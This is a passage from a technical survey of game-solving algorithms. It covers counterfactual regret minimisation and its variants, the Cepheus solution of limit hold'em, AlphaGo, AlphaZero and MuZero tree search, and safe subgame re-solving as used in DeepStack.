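Sampling requires more iterations than full CFR. For external sampling, the bound on regret is larger than for full CFR by a constant factor, about 7 for a bound that holds with 95% probability. But when the players make about equally many decisions, each pass visits roughly the square root of the number of histories, so external sampling needs less computation overall in large games. The bound for outcome sampling also grows as the probability of sampling the least likely playthrough shrinks, so it can be very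 loose.

Outcome sampling also lets a program learn while playing against an unknown opponent, because it can work from the opponent's observed moves. Full CFR needs the opponent's strategy at every iteration. When outcome sampling is used this way, the guarantee covers only the program's own regret. It doesn't ensure that the program has found an equilibrium, since the opponent may not be minimising regret.

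### Abstraction and its dangers

Even sampled CFR has to store a regret for every action at every information set, and limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Early programs therefore solved a smaller game and used its solution in the real one, a method called abstraction. In poker, this usually means sorting hands into groups, or buckets, and playing every hand in a bucket the same way.

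Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten buckets in each betting round by their chance of winning, with a bonus for hands whose final strength was still uncertain. This cut the game to 57 million information sets. After 2 billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, the strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand inside the simplified game. Using more buckets also improved play at full hold'em. The ten-bucket program beat the five-bucket one by 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Against a strong earlier program, the ten-bucket version won 36 thousandths per hand and the five-bucket version won 17.

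The figure of 2.2 assumes an opponent who sorts hands into the same buckets, which a real opponent need not do. The University of Alberta's 2007 competition program, Hyperborean, also came from a variant of CFR. Bowling and colleagues report that a perfect opponent could win 298 thousandths per hand from it in the real game. Polaris, another Alberta program, narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 thousandths per hand from it.

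The coarse buckets seem to have caused only part of this exploitability. In 2012 the Alberta group took the abstraction behind their 2011 program, which had an exploitability of 106, and searched within it for the strategy that would lose least to an unrestricted opponent. That strategy had an exploitability of 37, so about two thirds of the original program's exploitability came from preparing for an opponent who used the same buckets.

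For the same reason, a finer abstraction can sometimes produce a more exploitable strategy (Li and Huang, 2026, *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*). Some abstractions save more memory by making the program forget earlier cards. This often works well, but CFR's proof assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done, so its guarantee no longer applies.

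Buckets can also leave out information that matters. Suppose three of the shared cards are hearts, and a player holds the ace of hearts and the two of spades. A program that groups hands by their chance of winning puts this hand with other weak hands. But the player can bluff more aggressively, knowing that the opponent can't hold the best possible flush, which needs that ace.

Li and Huang's method detects such differences by running a few iterations of CFR without abstraction, then grouping hands that earn similar amounts at each point in the betting. They tested it on the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, in which players choose their bet sizes, and on a variant with two sets of shared cards. With 200 buckets and ten warm-up iterations, its exploitability in the two-board game was 80% lower than when hands were grouped by winning chances. In the ordinary game it was 7% worse with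 the same settings, and it needed at least 50 warm-up iterations to do better than grouping by winning chances. This fits the idea that winning chances are already a good guide to ordinary poker. Because the warm-up covers the full game, the method suits endgames like these better than whole games that are too large for even one pass.

### CFR+

In 2014 Oskari Tammelin published a faster version of CFR. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, replaced regret matching with a rule that resets negative totals to zero after every iteration:

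Qᵗ(a) = max(Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + new regret for a, 0)

The next strategy is proportional to these totals. Ordinary regret matching also ignores negative totals when it picks a strategy, but it keeps them in the running sum. In the double-scissors game, scissors has a total of −2 after the second round, so neither player plays it again until the fifth. Under the new rule the total is zero instead, and scissors returns in the fourth round with a probability of 44%.

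Tammelin at first had only experimental evidence for CFR+. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) supplied the proofs in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*. CFR+ differs from the original CFR in three other ways. It updates the players in turn instead of together, uses no sampling, and weights iteration t by t in the average strategy, so that the poor early strategies count for less.

The researchers tested CFR and CFR+ on ten random games, each a 1,000 by 1,000 table of payoffs. CFR took 510 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.001, and CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached that level after 10,000.

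The theory doesn't explain this gap, since the proven bound for CFR+ shrinks at the same 1/√T rate as the bound for CFR and is twice as large. Tammelin and colleagues proved, however, that the new rule adapts better when the best action changes. It has low regret even compared with a player who may switch actions a fixed number of times, while ordinary regret matching can do very badly by that standard. They offer this result only as a hint, and it doesn't prove that CFR+ reaches equilibrium sooner.

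### Cepheus solves heads-up limit hold'em

In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, was the first to essentially solve a game of hidden information that people play competitively.

By their count the game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, about a third of the figure in earlier papers. Hands that differ only in which suit is which are strategically identical, so merging them loses nothing. This leaves 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about a thousand times more than in any imperfect-information game solved before. Cepheus used no other abstraction.

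Uncompressed, the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes. The team rounded the values to whole numbers and sorted the cards so that similar hands were next to each other. The program could then predict each value from its neighbours and store only the errors, which compress well. CFR+ also helped because it keeps many regret totals at exactly zero. The compressed data took 10.9 terabytes on disk.

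The team split the game into 110,565 pieces according to the betting in the first round and the cards and betting in the second. One computer handled those two rounds and sent the starting probabilities for the pieces to 199 others, which sent back counterfactual values. Each pass took about an hour. The team stopped after 1,579 passes, which took 68.5 days and 900 processor-years of computation.

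The proofs guarantee convergence only for the average strategy, but the team had noticed that with CFR+ the current strategy usually converges too. In this case the final strategy was less exploitable than the average, so Cepheus plays the final one. This is safe without a proof because the team used the best-response method of Johanson and colleagues to calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against it, which was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

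To decide whether that was close enough to zero, the team imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck typically moves the result of one hand by about 5 big blinds, so over that many hands it typically moves the average by about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. An opponent playing perfectly against a strategy with an exploitability of 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand would still have a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The team therefore chose that exploitability as the threshold for "essentially solved", and Cepheus only just met it.

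The calculation also settled some old arguments among players. The dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand when both sides play perfectly, so the dealer has an advantage. Cepheus almost never opens by just calling as the dealer, which agrees with conventional advice. When it isn't the dealer, it plays a wider range of hands than most people do. These playing patterns come from one equilibrium, and other equilibria may have different ones.

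In the extended version of the paper, Bowling and colleagues used Cepheus to test earlier programs. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Program | Loss per hand to a perfect opponent | Loss per hand to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| **Polaris 2008** | 235 | 22 |
| **Hyperborean 2009** | 441 | 19 |
| **Hyperborean 2010** | 135 | 11 |
| **Hyperborean 2011** | 106 | 8 |
| **Cepheus** | 0.986 | 0 |

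Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than Polaris had, even though a perfect opponent could have won nearly twice as much from it as from Polaris. Its designers had solved the game in separate pieces, which allowed finer buckets but gave up any guarantee.

Cepheus also played 3.6 million hands against visitors to its website and won 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Many of those visitors were probably weak players. To identify the strong ones, the researchers ranked everyone with at least 500 hands on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, to avoid mistaking luck for skill. Cepheus still won 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the best fifth, well above a professional's usual target of 50.

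### Faster variants

CFR+ can be slow to recover from a terrible action. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give the example of a player choosing between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration plays each action a third of the time and loses about 333,333 on average, which leaves the first two actions with regrets of about 333,333 each. Each later iteration lowers the regret for the payoff of 0 by at most 1, so both CFR and CFR+ need 471,407 iterations before they always choose the payoff of 1.

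The remedy is to give old regrets less weight. In linear CFR, iteration t counts t times as much as the first, and the player settles on the best action after 970 iterations. Discounted CFR shrinks positive and negative regret totals at different rates, and it beat CFR+ in every game Brown and Sandholm tested.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) introduced predictive CFR+ in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*. The algorithm uses the latest regrets as a prediction of the next iteration's, and adds that prediction to the totals before choosing a strategy. Once the real regrets are known, it stores them in place of the prediction. If strategies change slowly, the prediction is nearly right, and the player has in effect reacted one step early.

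| Method | How it updates total regrets | Weight of iteration t in the average |
|---|---|---|
| **CFR** | Adds the new regrets | Equal |
| **CFR+** | Adds the new regrets, then raises negative totals to zero | t |
| **Linear CFR** | Multiplies the new regrets by t, then adds them | t |
| **Discounted CFR** | Multiplies positive totals by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) and halves negative ones, then adds the new regrets | t² |
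| **Predictive CFR+** | Same as CFR+, but adds a guess at the next regrets when choosing a strategy | t² |

Farina and colleagues compared the methods on 18 games. On Battleship and a pursuit game, predictive CFR+ had an error between a thousand and a million times smaller than the others after 500 iterations. On an endgame from a real no-limit poker match, it did only about as well as CFR+, and discounted CFR was fastest. Prediction accuracy seems to explain much of the difference. The average prediction error was around 0.001 in the poker endgame and about a hundred times smaller in Goofspiel, where predictive CFR+ clearly outperformed the other methods.

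Discounted CFR and predictive CFR+ are now the usual choices, and Li and Huang used both in their 2026 experiments. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a version that combines the two and converges faster than either outside poker. They also approximate it with neural networks for games with too many regrets to store in a table.

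Some programs save time by skipping actions whose regret is very negative. This doesn't work with CFR+, which keeps every regret total at zero or above. CFR+ also combines badly with sampling. Brown and Sandholm designed several of their variants to allow such skipping, and one of them also works with sampling.

### What CFR assumes and guarantees

CFR's regret bound holds against any sequence of opposing strategies, and the equilibrium strategy it produces keeps its worst-case guarantee against any opponent. CFR also needs no evaluator, because it follows every line of play to the end and uses the actual payoffs.

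Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) needs the rules of the game, including the probability of every chance event. Without sampling, it also needs to visit the whole game tree on every iteration. Limit hold'em was just small enough for this. No-limit hold'em is far too large, and the programs that mastered it ran CFR during play on the part of the game that remained.

CFR's guarantee of converging to a Nash equilibrium applies only to two-player zero-sum games, because the proof requires one player's gain to equal the other's loss. In games with more players, or where both sides can gain, CFR still drives each player's regret towards zero, but this leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to a single fixed strategy while the others carried on as before. This condition applies to the players' joint choices, including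 any correlation between them. Averaging each player's strategy separately discards that correlation, so the resulting strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium.

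## 2016 to 2020: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero

Counterfactual regret minimisation solved limit hold'em because the game was just small enough for a program to visit all of it. Go is far too large for that. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put a typical game at about 150 moves with 250 legal choices at each, compared with 80 moves and 35 choices in chess. Alpha-beta search had worked well in chess but failed in Go because nobody could write a formula that judged Go positions well.

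In 2006 Go programs began to use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which doesn't need such a formula. It judges a position by playing quick games, called rollouts, from there to the end. As it plays them, it builds a tree of future positions, favoring moves that have done best or that it has tried least. This brought Go programs to a strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree but used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

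### How the search works

The policy network assigns a prior probability P(s, a) to each legal move a in position s, which is high for moves that look promising. The value network estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. For each move in the tree, the program also stores a visit count N(s, a) and the average result Q(s, a) of the simulations that went through it.

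Each simulation in AlphaZero, a later program in the series, has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program keeps following the move with the highest score until it leaves the tree. The score, known as PUCT, is Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a)), where c is a constant.
2. **Expansion.** The program adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network gives its legal moves their priors.
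3. **Evaluation.** The value network scores the new position. If the game is over, the program uses the real result instead.
4. **Backup.** The program works back along the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. It flips the sign of the value at every step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The second part of the PUCT score is an exploration bonus. It favours moves with high priors and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits add up, so the move's average result matters increasingly. The search uses the same rule to choose moves for both players in the tree.

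Suppose a position has two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with a prior of 0.4. Let c be 1, and let untried moves have an average of zero. The values in the fifth column are invented.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value returned | Visits afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | A (higher prior) | +0.2 | 1, 0 |
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.40 | A | −0.2 | 2, 0 |
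| **3** | 0.28 | 0.57 | B | +0.3 | 2, 1 |
| **4** | 0.35 | 0.65 | B | +0.1 | 2, 2 |
| **5** | 0.40 | 0.47 | B | +0.2 | 2, 3 |
| **6** | 0.45 | 0.42 | A | 0 | 3, 3 |
| **7** | 0.37 | 0.44 | B | +0.2 | 3, 4 |
| **8** | 0.40 | 0.41 | B | +0.2 | 3, 5 |

Move A looks good at first, but the second simulation looks one move deeper and finds a strong reply by the opponent, so A's average falls to zero. The sixth simulation returns to A even though B has the better average, because A's bonus has grown. After eight simulations the program plays B, which has the most visits. If the averages stayed at 0 for A and 0.2 for B, B would have about 90% of the visits after 800 simulations.

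### AlphaGo

The first AlphaGo learned in three stages. First, a policy network learned to predict human players' next moves from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy of this network then played against its own earlier versions and learned from the results, until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. Finally, a value network learned to predict who would win when the improved copy played itself.

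Each position used to train the value network came from a different game. When Silver and colleagues had trained it on many positions from the same human games, it memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones.

During play, AlphaGo took its priors from the network that imitated humans, which worked better in the search than the stronger self-play version. The researchers suggested that this was because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout, and it won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

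AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### AlphaGo Zero and the training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games and rollouts used by AlphaGo. It started from random play and used a single network for both the priors p and the value v.

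1. The program plays games against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. For the first 30 moves it picks each move with a probability equal to its share of the visits, so that the games vary. After that it picks the most visited move.
2. For every position, it stores the shares of visits, π, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
3. The network trains on positions from recent games, learning to predict π and z.
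4. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one, it takes over the self-play.

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − [sum over a of π(a) × log p(a)] + k × ‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the priors match the search's visit shares. In the example above, the search turned priors of 60% and 40% into shares of 37.5% and 62.5%. The second term is 0.76 for the old priors and would fall to its minimum of 0.66 if the network learned the shares exactly. The last term, where k is a small constant, discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training data.

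The loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, which gives the network a stronger player to imitate. Each improvement in the network then strengthens the next search. The actual game results correct errors in the value estimates.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger even after 40 days of training. Silver and colleagues measured strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The trained network was rated 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, and 5,185 when it searched. AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 was between the two.

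After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. A version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught program learned surprisingly late about ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners study early.

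### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applies almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess and shogi games can end in draws. It also drops AlphaGo Zero's use of the Go board's symmetry and updates a single network continuously instead of testing each new one. It ran 800 simulations per move in training and used nearly the same settings for all three games.

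AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games of chess against itself, generated on 5,000 AI chips. The researchers estimated that it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours. AlphaZero then played 100-game matches at one minute per move against Stockfish in chess, the 2017 computer champion Elmo in shogi, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days in Go.

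| Program | Opponent | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo** | Fan Hui | 5 | 5 | – | 0 |
| **AlphaGo Lee** | Lee Sedol | 5 | 4 | – | 1 |
| **AlphaGo Zero, 3 days** | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | 100 | – | 0 |
| **AlphaGo Zero, 40 days** | AlphaGo Master | 100 | 89 | – | 11 |
| **AlphaZero (chess)** | Stockfish | 100 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| **AlphaZero (shogi)** | Elmo | 100 | 90 | 2 | 8 |
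| **AlphaZero (Go)** | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 100 | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, 25 of them with the white pieces. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Silver and colleagues suggested why such a narrow search could win. Alpha-beta search passes the best score up the tree at every step, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. MCTS averages many evaluations, and their errors tend to cancel. This explanation is plausible, but the matches don't test it because the programs also had different evaluators. In 2020, Stockfish closed much of the gap in evaluation by adding a small neural network while keeping alpha-beta.

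These results all show that the programs were stronger than the opponents they had played, but don't measure how exploitable the programs were.

### MuZero learns the rules it needs

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a learned model that has three parts:

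- A representation function turns what the program has seen, such as the recent board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- A prediction function gives the priors and the value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

The search works as before, except that it moves between hidden states instead of boards. MuZero trains the three parts together, following five real moves from each stored position and adding up the errors in the predicted priors, values and rewards. A hidden state only has to contain whatever helps to predict those, so it need not describe the board.

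MuZero doesn't check whether moves inside the search tree are legal. The network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its games. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result. MuZero still relies on the real game for the legal moves in the current position and for the final result.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, while using a smaller network to evaluate each position. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even when it searched for ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training.

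The researchers also tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where earlier planning programs had done poorly. Its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program. It beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. Longer searches helped much less than in Go, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move, probably because the learned model was less accurate.

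*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), a study of what the learned model represents, cites later versions of MuZero that handle chance events, learn Atari games from limited data, and control video compression. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. Some programs for games with hidden information, such as MAPLE, also build on AlphaZero-style search.

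### Steady payoffs and payoffs that an opponent can change

MCTS and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) both limit regret, but they don't mean quite the same thing by it. MCTS descends from a problem about slot machines, or "bandits". Each machine pays out at random around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. Regret here is how much less the player wins than by always using the best machine. A rule called UCB1 keeps it low by choosing the machine with the highest value of

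average payoff so far + C × √(ln N / n)

where N is the total number of plays, n is the number of plays on this machine, and C is a constant. The regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of N. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári used this rule to choose moves throughout a game tree and called the result UCT. The PUCT formula adds the policy network's prior and changes the shape of the bonus.

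The regret bound for regret matching, the rule inside CFR, holds even when an opponent chooses the payoffs, but it grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The bandit rule's bound grows with the logarithm. After 10,000 rounds, the square root is 100 and the logarithm is about 9, so the bandit rule has a much better guarantee when payoffs are steady.

UCB1 can fail completely when payoffs aren't steady, because it never randomises. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. An opponent who knows that the first player uses UCB1 can predict every choice and win every round. In hindsight, the better of always showing heads and always showing tails would have at least broken even, so the first player's regret is at least 1 point per round, however many rounds they play.

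In a Go search, a move's average payoff changes as the search finds better replies. But every position has one value under best play, so the averages settle and UCT converges to perfect play. In a game where both players move at the same time, the payoffs may never settle.

Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2009), in *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, showed what can go wrong by running UCT for both players in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the players split 100 points each round. The table shows the row player's points.

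| Row player's move | vs rock | vs paper | vs scissors | Average vs equal thirds | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 50 | 25 | 100 | 58.3 | 6.25% |
| **Paper** | 75 | 50 | 45 | 56.7 | 62.5% |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 55 | 50 | 35 | 31.25% |

UCT settled on playing each move a third of the time. An opponent who always chose rock against that mixture would average 58.3 points instead of 50. The two copies of UCT always made the same move and tied, so both estimated that every move was worth 50 points and neither changed its strategy. UCT finds the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors only because playing each move a third of the time is the equilibrium there.

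The result also depended on the exploration constant. With C set to 100 for one player and 50 for the other, the first player chose scissors 81% of the time after about a million iterations. An opponent who always played rock would win 87.5 points a round against that player.

Shafiei and colleagues then used CFR to exploit UCT in a five-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. An equilibrium strategy won only 50.6 of every 100 points against UCT. A counter-strategy built to beat UCT won 84.5, but a best response to that counter-strategy won 99.5. As in poker, most of the extra winnings required a strategy that could itself be exploited.

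One remedy is to use a different selection rule in the tree. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel*, from 2013, tested several, and all were less exploitable than UCT. The two best were regret matching and online outcome sampling, and the latter approaches an equilibrium over time.

However, a rule that handles changing payoffs isn't always enough for a guarantee. *Analysis of Hannan consistent selection for Monte Carlo tree search* explains that in games with hidden information, the rule must keep regret low with respect to counterfactual values. Calculating these values requires either a pass through the whole game or sampling with noisy corrections, and ordinary MCTS does neither.

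### Search as a cautious update to the policy

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found another way to understand AlphaZero's search. They showed that its visit shares approximately solve this problem: choose the probabilities y that maximise

[sum over a of Q(a) × y(a)] − λ × [sum over a of P(a) × log(P(a) / y(a))]

The first part rewards moves with high average results. The second penalizes departing from the policy network's priors P. The penalty's strength is λ = c√N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations so far and |A| is the number of legal moves. As N grows, λ shrinks towards zero, and the search relies less on the priors and more on its own results.

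The exact solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. AlphaZero sends each simulation to the move where one more visit would increase the quantity above at the fastest rate, so the visit shares follow the exact solution even though the program never computes it. In the two-move example, the exact solution after eight simulations is 43% for A and 57% for B. The visit shares are 40% and 60%, counting one extra visit per move as the researchers do.

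With few simulations, the visit shares can match the exact solution much less closely. The search may need many more visits before a newly found good move shows up in those shares, and a move with no visits contributes nothing to training. Grill and colleagues therefore used the exact solution to choose moves, guide the search and train the network, and tested this on a scaled-down MuZero.

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the new version did far better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and about as well with 24 or more. Most of the gain came from better training targets at 5 simulations, and from better choices inside the search at 50. The researchers expected similar gains for AlphaZero but didn't test board games. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) builds on their work to make the search faster.

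The formula also shows why this search can't find a mixed strategy by itself. If every move has the same value, the first part is the same whatever the probabilities are, so the best choice is to copy the priors and avoid the penalty. In the double-scissors game, where all three moves are worth zero at equilibrium, a search with perfect values would return whatever mixture the network suggested.

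### What the search assumes and guarantees

AlphaZero and MuZero rely on both players seeing the full state of the game, so that the search can start from the real position. They also rely on each position having one value under best play, which isn't true when information is hidden. That value doesn't depend on how the players reached the position, except where the rules make the history part of the state. In chess, MuZero's network takes the last 100 positions as input because repeated positions can lead to a draw.

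The search models the opponent as a copy of the program, choosing both sides' moves with the same formula, priors and values. When its estimates are wrong, the program may miss a strong reply for the same reason it would fail to play that move itself. Researchers later trained opponents to find such weaknesses in Go programs.

MCTS with the UCT rule converges to perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit. With PUCT, this also requires every move to have a prior above zero, because a move with a zero prior never receives an exploration bonus. MuZero's search can at best find perfect play in its learned model, which may differ from the real game.

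None of this guarantees anything about a search of practical length. AlphaZero's search in Go runs 800 simulations over about 250 legal moves, an average of about three visits per move, so its strength depends mostly on how good the networks are.

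## 2017 to 2019: search in no-limit poker with DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet up to all their chips. The two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with about 10¹³ in limit hold'em and about 10¹⁷⁰ in Go. Until 2017, the leading no-limit programs used abstraction to shrink the game to about 10¹⁴ situations, which counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) could handle. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

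Go programs handle a game of this size by searching from the current position. The poker programs DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus do something similar. This first required a way to analyse part of a game without giving the opponent something to exploit, a problem that doesn't arise in Go.

### The trouble with solving one part alone

A subgame is the rest of a game from some point on. In Go it starts from one position, but in poker it starts from many histories, one for each combination of hidden cards. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) defines a subgame so that if a player can't tell two histories apart, it contains both or neither. A poker subgame is therefore everything that can follow a given sequence of bets and shared cards.

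To solve a subgame, a program needs to know how likely each starting history is. The obvious approach is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed in advance. The program adds an artificial chance move that deals the starting histories with the blueprint's probabilities, then solves the game from there. Researchers call this kind of artificial opening a gadget, and this version the Bayesian gadget.

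*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies to show how this can fail. Player 2 chooses heads or tails, and then player 1 chooses without seeing player 2's choice. Player 1 wins 1 point from player 2 if both chose heads, 2 points if both chose tails, and nothing otherwise. The subgame is player 1's decision, and it starts from two histories.

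If player 2 chose heads with probability p, player 1's average winnings are

heads: p

tails: 2 × (1 − p)

Heads is better if p is above two thirds, and tails is better if p is below it. At exactly two thirds, both choices win 2/3 of a point, so any mixture of them does equally well. In the game's only equilibrium, each player chooses heads two thirds of the time.

Suppose the blueprint is this exact equilibrium. The Bayesian gadget then sets p to 2/3, so every strategy for player 1 is a correct solution of the subgame, including always choosing heads. Player 2 can respond to that strategy by switching to tails and lose nothing. Solving the subgame may therefore raise player 1's exploitability from 0 to 2/3. If the estimate of p is slightly too high or too low, the solver will choose always heads or always tails, and player 2 can beat either one.

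Non-locality is another problem, because the right strategy in a subgame can depend on payoffs elsewhere in the game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss that only player 1 sees. Player 1 can either sell the coin, for 0.50 if it landed heads or −0.50 if it landed tails, or make player 2 guess the result for a stake of 1. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. If the two sale prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing subgame is unchanged.

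### Re-solving with a way out

Burch and colleagues' fix, called re-solving, lets the opponent choose, for each hand, whether to enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff and stop.

1. For every hand the opponent could hold at the start of the subgame, the program calculates the most that hand could win on average against the blueprint. This is the payment for that hand.
2. It deals the starting histories at random. Their probabilities depend on the cards and the program's own strategy, and leave out how likely the opponent was to get there.
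3. The opponent sees their own hand and chooses between the payment and the subgame.
4. The program solves this enlarged game and uses its own part of the solution in the real one.

The opponent can always take the payment instead of entering the subgame, so every hand is worth at least that much. The program can always keep playing the blueprint, and then no hand gains by entering. So in an equilibrium of the enlarged game, no hand wins more by entering than it could have won against the blueprint. This holds whichever hands the opponent tends to bring into the subgame, so the program doesn't need to guess which hands those are.

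It follows that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint:

exploitability(refined strategy) ≤ exploitability(blueprint)

The theorem requires that:

- The game has two players, is zero-sum, and lets players remember everything they have seen and done.
- The subgame contains every history consistent with what both players know in common.
- The program has followed the blueprint up to that point.
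- The payments are the opponent's exact best-response values against the blueprint.
- The program solves the enlarged game exactly.

The method makes no assumption about how the opponent plays. Kubicek and colleagues point out that if the program refines its strategy again later in the same hand, it must base the new calculation on the strategy it has just adopted. Burch and colleagues also proved a bound for approximate solutions, under which re-solving both players' strategies raises exploitability by at most (n − 1) × ε₁ + ε₂. Here n is the number of information sets at the start of the subgame, ε₁ is the exploitability of the original strategy, and ε₂ is the exploitability of the new one within the enlarged game.

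Re-solving is safe, but it may not improve on the blueprint. In the pennies game, suppose player 1's blueprint chooses heads half the time. Player 2 then loses 0.5 points on average with heads and 1 point with tails, so the payments are −0.5 and −1. Player 1 must choose heads at least half the time to keep player 2 from doing better with heads, and at most half the time to keep player 2 from doing better with tails. The only solution is the blueprint itself, which has an exploitability of 1/6.

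The method's main aim was to save memory rather than to improve the blueprint. Burch and colleagues' algorithm, CFR-D, stores a strategy only for the early part of the game, called the trunk. On every iteration it solves each subgame, passes the resulting values back to the trunk and discards the subgame strategy. During play it reconstructs that strategy by re-solving. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes these two ideas, splitting up the game and re-solving safely, as the core of many modern search algorithms.

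### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that re-solves every time it has to act and never stores a strategy for the whole game. Between decisions it stores its own range, which is the probability that it holds each possible hand given how it has played, and an upper limit on what each of the opponent's hands should be able to win.

At each decision, DeepStack

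1. builds a tree of the possible bets from the current situation, usually to the end of the betting round;
2. gives the opponent the choice between entering and a payment, using the stored limits as the payments;
3. runs 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant on the tree, or 2,000 in the last betting round;
4. picks an action at random from the resulting probabilities for the hand it actually holds, and discards the rest of the strategy.

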